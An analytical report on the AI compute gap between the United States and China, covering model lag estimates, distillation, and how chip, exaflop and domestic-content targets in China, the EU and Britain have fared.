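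The developer with the most compute therefore reaches each new ability first, and others follow. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Software that already reads handwriting with over 99% accuracy can hardly improve, so followers catch up and the leader's extra chips add little. In direct contests, however, a small advantage can decide the result.

Computer hacking is such a contest, and Kimi K3 did much worse at it than on general tests. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in an evaluation by the American and British governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Both governments have an interest in the result, but the gap is large enough to show that a single overall figure for the Chinese lag can be misleading.

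### How many months ten times the compute is worth

Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on this index by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, slightly below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, released in April. By Epoch's rough estimates, Moonshot used about a sixteenth of the training compute behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 in August.

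Later estimates of the lag are shorter. At the end of May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, at an average of four months since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes the same figure to a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Estimates of a few weeks date from Kimi K3's release in July, and American developers have advanced since then. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By mid-November both OpenAI and Anthropic had even newer models.

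The lag may also grow and shrink in cycles. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how a leading developer jumps ahead with a new idea, such as reasoning, and the others then work out how it was done. An estimate of the lag made just before such a jump will differ greatly from one made just after.

A simple calculation shows how a large hardware gap can produce a short lag. If both countries use the same methods and their compute grows at the same rate, the follower has today what the leader had some time ago:

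lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If efficiency also improves 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 10-to-1 advantage in compute then equals a lead of ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the lead would be about seven months. A Chinese lag of seven to ten months can therefore be explained without assuming that Chinese developers are unusually good at improving efficiency.

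If rented chips bring the ratio down to 6 to 1, the expected lag at 15-fold growth falls from ten months to eight. A lag of four months is harder to explain, because it implies an effective gap of only 2.5 to 1. Chinese developers would have to make up a further factor of 2.4 to 4, perhaps by putting a larger share of their compute into a single model or by copying.

If training runs stopped growing in the future and efficiency alone improved, threefold a year, the same formula implies that a follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware would need 25 months to reach the leader's present level. The delay would be that long even though the leader had not become any stronger relative to its rival.

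### What followers can copy

Followers have long used published research to catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But American developers can also adopt what DeepSeek publishes. The follower also has to work out which ideas matter, then spend perhaps three months on a new training run while the leader keeps advancing. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so even with copying, they need a lot of compute for research.

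Training on a stronger model's answers helps the follower more than the leader, which has no stronger model to copy. The follower sends the model many questions and trains on the replies, a technique developers loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while researchers have transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to other models with about 4 billion.

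Epoch's evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, the savings were several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. The smaller models retained only part of R1's ability. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. A several-fold reduction is about what is needed to explain a four-month lag.

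American developers could limit this by keeping their best models to themselves or to selected customers, or by keeping their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secrecy could make developers with little compute take considerably longer to catch up, but wouldn't prevent them from doing so in the long run as long as some progress is still shared. A company that withholds its best model also gives up revenue that pays for its chips.

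### Having a good model and running it at scale

American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so China can match a single training run with a much smaller total. In his 2025 commentary, Heim compares compute to factories. A manufacturer with one factory can still make a flagship product, but it can't make as many units or test as many new designs as a competitor with ten.

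In training, the larger total of compute mostly allows for more failed attempts. A developer can test more ideas and run several large projects at once, and the country can support more than one or two leading developers. AI developers spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI. As AI systems take over more of this research, a developer with more chips can also run more of these systems as researchers, which could widen the gap in models even if the gap in hardware stayed the same.

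Having more compute gives a country a nearly proportional advantage in running AI models. If both countries run the same model on equally suitable chips, the one with ten times the compute can serve ten times as many users, or run ten times as many AI agents in its offices and laboratories. Customers experience a shortage as usage limits, such as DeepSeek's limits on long conversations in November 2026. Comparing the two countries in exaflops somewhat overstates the advantage, because China's stock of chips compares better on memory bandwidth.

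Chinese companies regularly release their best models for anyone to download, which adds to the advantage of having more hardware. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters within two weeks of the model's release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. An American cloud company can run the model on its own chips without repeating Moonshot's research, so any efficiency gains in Kimi K3 are most useful to whoever has the most hardware to run it on.

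## Whether fixed production and procurement targets work

Governments that want more hardware often set a fixed target for the quantity or share to reach by a given year. In the few cases with a public result, they have tended to meet targets for installed capacity, which they count themselves, and miss targets for market share, which also depends on what other countries build. Meeting a target on time doesn't guarantee useful capacity. In 2024, China was ahead of its computing goals while many of its new data centres reportedly stood idle.

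### What a ministry can check

A ministry with an exaflop target can count the chips in delivery records and multiply by the manufacturer's rating. This gives the chips' theoretical capacity but doesn't show whether anyone has connected them or found work for them. Ratings can also rise faster than the hardware improves. Huawei's Ascend 910B is rated 80 teraflops (trillion operations per second) higher than the original 910 at 16-bit precision, but CSET attributes only 75% of the theoretical increase to better hardware.

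Gigawatt targets are harder to fake because a grid company can read a meter. A developer could still claim credit for connecting an empty building, or fill it with old chips that use a lot of power for little computing. Officials could catch many false claims by comparing a site's claimed exaflops with its electricity use. A site that claims 100 exaflops of H100s should have about 100,000 chips and draw about 130 megawatts at full load. If its meter shows an average of 40 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or missing.

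Officials can verify a target for the number of chips bought using only invoices and serial numbers. But buyers can meet it with the cheapest models, since a hundred thousand A100s count the same as a hundred thousand H100s, which are about three times as fast. Buyers can also leave the chips in storage, or connect them too poorly to train a large model.

A domestic-content share takes more work to check because officials have to trace parts through several layers of suppliers. A Huawei chip with Korean memory may pass as Chinese. If the rule covers all of a data centre's equipment, the operator can meet part of the share with Chinese racks, cables and cooling.

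No ministry can verify by itself whether a country has met a target set as a share of world production, because most of the production is abroad and the estimates come from market researchers. A government could also meet the target without building anything, if output elsewhere fell or if it switched from counting chips made in the country to counting the revenue of companies based there.

### China's 300 exaflops

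In October 2023 six Chinese government bodies set a goal of more than 300 exaflops of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. China had 197 exaflops at the time, according to OODA Loop. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) also sets interim targets of 220 exaflops for 2023 and 260 for 2024.

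Going from 197 to 300 exaflops in about two years required growth of 23% a year. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) puts the total's usual growth at about 30% a year. By the end of 2024 the total was 280 exaflops, including 90 for AI, according to ministry figures reported by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). China needed only 7% more growth in 2025, so it almost certainly reached the goal, though the ministry doesn't appear to have announced a result. Because the goal required slower growth than usual, reaching it is weak evidence that the target made anyone build more.

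The AI target is harder to judge because officials seem to have changed how they count. The goal for AI was 35% of the 300-exaflop total, or 105 exaflops. In August 2025 a vice-minister said that AI computing power had reached 788 exaflops in June. At 30% annual growth, China's total computing power would have been about 320 exaflops by then, less than half of what he gave for AI alone.

Numerical precision probably explains most of the jump. The 788 is a 16-bit figure. The 2023 plan doesn't state a precision, but its glossary equates one exaflop with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, which suggests 32 bits. Each Tianhe-2A peaks at about 100 petaflops at 64 bits, so five would do half an exaflop at 64 bits and about one at 32. An H100's rating is about 15 times higher at 16 bits than at 32, because the chip has special circuits for low-precision work. Officials could therefore have declared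 the AI goal met seven times over just by changing the unit. There is no sign that they changed it in order to meet the goal, since they were on course anyway.

Outsiders can't easily check these totals. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* arrived at an early figure of 135 exaflops partly by counting servers, and CAICT belongs to the ministry that sets the targets. Comparisons with supercomputers don't help much. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* calculates that 100 exaflops would cost about $30 billion at the price of El Capitan, an American supercomputer, and concludes that the Chinese figures must measure something else. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares a later official total of 1,882 exaflops with the Top500 list of supercomputers. The gap between them isn't evidence of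 hidden capacity, because the Top500 ranks machines by their 64-bit performance and includes only those whose owners submit results.

### Targets for a share of the chip market

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) lists China's older goal of being 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2025. There doesn't appear to be an official result, and any figure would depend on whether officials counted chips by number or by value and whether they included foreign-owned factories in China. China probably fell short for AI chips, at least. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers will cover about 76% of the country's demand for them in 2030, five years after the deadline. Foreign controls on chipmaking machines and memory are an obvious cause.

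The European Union's target is much better documented. In 2021 the European Commission set a goal of producing 20% of the world's cutting-edge chips, by value, in 2030. The auditors judged the EU very unlikely to reach it, citing the Commission's own forecast of 11.7%.

They also found that the Commission's baseline didn't match its target. The baseline, 10% for 2020, was the share of revenue across the whole chip industry that went to companies with headquarters in the EU, but the target was for cutting-edge chips. The Commission defined these as chips below 5 nanometres, a label for the newest manufacturing processes. In 2020 only two companies, in Taiwan and South Korea, made chips even at 5 nanometres, and the auditors say that the EU had no production below 22, so its starting share of the chips in the target was zero.

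The planned funding didn't match the target either. ASML estimated in 2022 that reaching a 20% share would take $264 billion of investment by 2030. The Commission expected its Chips Act to bring in at least €86 billion, but it directly controlled only about €4.5 billion of that, and most of the rest depended on member states and companies. None of the member states the auditors visited had said what it would contribute to the 20% target, and a chipmaker had put the only two cutting-edge projects on hold. Intel has since scrapped its planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*.

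EU chip capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but its share of the world total fell because other countries were building too. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a projection that capacity will grow by 38% by 2030 but that the EU's share will stay at about 8%. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) projects an increase of only 30%. The Commission's latest progress report puts the EU's share of the market by revenue at 9%, according to ICT Business' *2026 EU Report Shows Digital Progress, Urges Closing Structural Gaps*.

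Not every government with a target for its share of chip production can succeed. Taiwan wants 80% of advanced chip production by 2033. If it reached that and the EU reached its 20% target, nothing would be left for the United States, South Korea or Japan.

The Commission may also have chosen the wrong product. The shortage that prompted the Chips Act hit carmakers and other users of older chips, and European companies expected to need mostly chips of 65 to 90 nanometres. Still, Lotito reports that yearly investment in EU chipmaking rose to about five times its earlier level, although most of the new factories haven't started production. The target was out of reach, but the subsidies and faster approvals that came with it probably brought some of that investment forward.

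### Britain's exascale computer

Britain missed its best-known target for lack of money. In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale computer, capable of at least one exaflop at 64-bit precision. A new government cancelled the £800 million project in August 2024, saying that its predecessor hadn't budgeted for it. In June 2025 ministers revived the plan as a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, with up to £750 million in funding.

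Measured at lower precision, Britain had passed one exaflop long before the new machine could be ready. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* reports that Isambard-AI, in Bristol, does over 21 exaflops at 8 bits but only about 250 petaflops, a quarter of an exaflop, at 64 bits. A minister who had promised an exaflop without specifying the precision could have used Isambard-AI to claim the target was met.

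### China's idle data centres

The 2023 Chinese plan also set a goal of 50 AI computing centres by 2025. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites an estimate that builders were already working on 70 in 2024. Local officials and companies went much further. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports more than 500 announced projects in 2023 and 2024, at least 150 of which were complete by the end of 2024.

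Reports of idle data centres began in early 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained*. By that September, renting Nvidia's AI chips cost less in China than in the United States, the opposite of what export controls should have caused. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes reports of a plan to sell the surplus computing power. Sixth Tone reported that a new centre in Zhengzhou was giving local companies free vouchers.

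The most quoted figure is that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces it to Chinese news outlets, through Caiwei Chen's investigation for MIT Technology Review. Her own sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers. They were well placed to see failed projects, but they weren't a representative sample. The figure is also an upper limit and applies only to new capacity. The low rents are better evidence of a surplus because they reflect many transactions, though they don't show how large it was.

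Several causes seem to have combined. TechRadar says that some centres were in poor locations and that the government encouraged local officials to speed up construction. An official who wants to report a finished centre has little reason to wait for customers. Chinese media quoted by Data Center Knowledge blamed operators who overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that some data centres were out of date before they were fully running.

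The planners had foreseen part of this problem, and in the 2023 plan they told officials to examine new projects more strictly in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use. But rack space counted as in use even when the chips in it sat idle, and local governments had their own reasons to approve projects.

The central government later put more emphasis on how computing capacity is used. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that vice-minister Xiong Jijun promised in August 2025 to guide where local governments build, make better use of existing capacity and speed up work on a national computing platform. 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a secondary source, reports that 1.45 million of the 2.45 million petaflops, or 59%, were connected to a national monitoring and scheduling platform by July 2026.

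Some of the idle centres have probably gained users because of the shortage of late 2026, so the surplus looks more like bad timing than pure waste. But leaving AI chips idle is expensive. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023 could earn about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years, so an owner who left it idle for that time gave up more in potential income than the chip cost.

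Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, thinks the same mistake could happen worldwide. In February 2026 he warned that companies wanted to build a decade's worth of data centres in a year or two without having worked out what they would be used for (Gao, *China's top chipmaker warns rushed AI capacity could sit idle*). He compared the boom to data centres in China's suburbs that had never found tenants (Tom's Hardware, *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain*). Zhao has some credibility because his company sells chips to the builders.

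Six months later SMIC reported that its quarterly profit had risen 262%, and Zhao credited demand for AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). This doesn't refute his warning, because builders' purchases would keep a foundry's sales high during a boom whether or not the data centres later filled up.

### The case for fixing a target

A fixed target is most useful when it comes with a promise to buy. Suppose a memory factory costs 10 billion yuan and would earn 3 billion a year after running costs if it sold everything it made. It would pay for itself in 3.3 years. If it sold only 40% of its output, that would take 8.3 years. Its product could be obsolete by then, so a bank might refuse to lend the money. If buyers commit to purchasing 70% of the output, the factory pays for itself within 4.8 years even if nobody else buys anything.

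A national exaflop target doesn't give a memory factory's bank the security of firm orders, because it doesn't oblige anyone to buy the memory. Firm orders can work without a national target, as when Nvidia used its TSMC capacity for chips that OpenAI and Google had already ordered.

Lotito reports that the EU's first Chips Act concentrated on supply, and that weak demand and poorly coordinated purchasing could leave new factories under-used. The evidence is thin, since only seven companies answered the survey of industrial users. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a second Chips Act with more emphasis on public procurement and on connecting chipmakers with customers. Amandine Reix, a French official, told a conference that she still wanted proof of European demand for the advanced foundry that the second Act proposes.

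A fixed date also lets grid companies and developers plan for the same quantity in the same year, so each takes less risk. In Britain this hasn't worked well, because the body that plans the grid expected much less demand than the ministry that set the 6 GW target.

A purchase commitment puts the risk on the buyer. If better chips appear or demand falls, the government has to pay for hardware it no longer wants. Public money may also go to factories that companies would have built anyway, a danger the European Court of Auditors raises about EU subsidies.

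### The case for letting targets change

The auditors criticised the EU for reassessing its chip policy too rarely in a fast-changing industry. The first formal review wasn't due until September 2026, three years after the Chips Act took effect. The auditors recommended an urgent "reality check" and regular monitoring so that the Commission could correct course earlier.

Suppliers may stop believing in a target if officials lower it whenever they are about to miss it. A government can avoid this by setting fixed targets only for the things that take longest to build. A chip factory takes four or five years to build, according to the auditors, so its owner needs a commitment of about that length. The choice of chips can wait until the data center has power. A planner could commit to electricity and factory orders for five years, and decide every year which chips to buy and how many.

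A government can also tie its target to a rival's capacity by a formula. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, proposed limiting China's total AI compute to 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The United States would adjust its export rules as both totals changed.

Moolenaar's limit would never go out of date, but officials would first have to agree on the ratio of Chinese to American compute. The Institute for Progress puts America's lead at about 11 to 1 when compute is counted by data-centre location, which means China has 9% of America's compute and could still import some chips. The lead is 8.1 to 1 when compute is counted by the user's home country, which would give China 12% and put it over the limit already. ChinaTalk notes that Moolenaar also wants to take memory and network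 speed into account, which would make the measure fairer but give officials more to disagree about.

### What a domestic-content quota costs

A quota reduces the computing power a country can install now, in the hope that its own factories will supply more later. If domestic chips are scarce, the quota also limits imports:

most foreign chips allowed = domestic chips × (1 − quota) ÷ quota

With a 50% domestic quota by number, data centres can install one foreign chip for each domestic one. An 80% quota allows only one foreign chip for every four domestic ones, which is why Tom's Hardware expects such a rule to cap China's planned data-centre grid at whatever SMIC can produce.

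Suppose a country's factories make a million AI chips this year, each half as fast as an H100, and its data centre operators also want to import a million H100s a year. Without a quota, they import all the H100s they want, and domestic production grows by 30% a year. A quota requiring 80% of the chips they buy to be domestic cuts imports to 250,000 in the first year, but guaranteed sales make domestic production grow faster. The table shows the total capacity installed since the start, in millions of H100-equivalents.

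| Year | No quota | 80% quota, domestic production grows 60% a year | 80% quota, domestic production grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 8.2 |

If the quota doubles the growth rate to 60%, the country is ahead by the fifth year. If growth rises only to 40%, it doesn't catch up until the seventh. A 50% quota would not reduce capacity in the first year, because the million domestic chips would allow a million imports. A government could therefore lose less capacity by raising its quota gradually as domestic supply grows.

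Memory supply rather than demand limited Huawei's output in 2026, so a stricter quota in China would mostly raise prices at first. It would increase supply only if memory makers and foundries used the extra revenue to build new production lines, which would take several years.

But the quota may hold China back less than the example suggests. The US government doesn't allow sales of Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the older ones. A rule against buying foreign chips has no effect if nobody will sell them. The quota would do more harm if American policy changed and Chinese data centres had to turn down better hardware.

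### How each target responds to change

Suppose a country with no AI chips plans to install a million, each equivalent to an H100. They would provide 1,000 exaflops at 16-bit precision and need 1.3 gigawatts. Its rival has 1,000 exaflops and expects to add another 1,000 by the same date, so a target of half the rival's stock on that date would also be 1,000 exaflops. The table shows what happens to each kind of target if one assumption changes. In each case, new chips draw as much power as old ones, and both countries can get the better chips and software.

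| Target | Chips double in performance | Software efficiency triples | Rival doubles its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exaflops | Half a million chips are enough | Same hardware does three times the planned work; a third of it would meet the original need | Target stays the same; the country ends with a third of the rival's stock instead of half |
| 1.3 gigawatts | Same power runs 2,000 exaflops | Same power does three times the planned work | Target stays the same; the country ends with a third of the rival's stock |
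| 1 million chips | Same number gives 2,000 exaflops | Same chips do three times the planned work | Target stays the same; the country ends with a third of the rival's stock |
| 80% domestic chips | Share stays the same; the quota costs more if only foreign chips improve | Share stays the same; slower domestic chips matter less if the need is fixed | Share stays the same, but it limits the imports the country could use to respond |
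| Half the rival's stock | Rises to 1,500 exaflops, or 750,000 of the new chips | Stays the same, though both countries can do three times the work | Rises to 1,500 exaflops, or 1.5 million chips |
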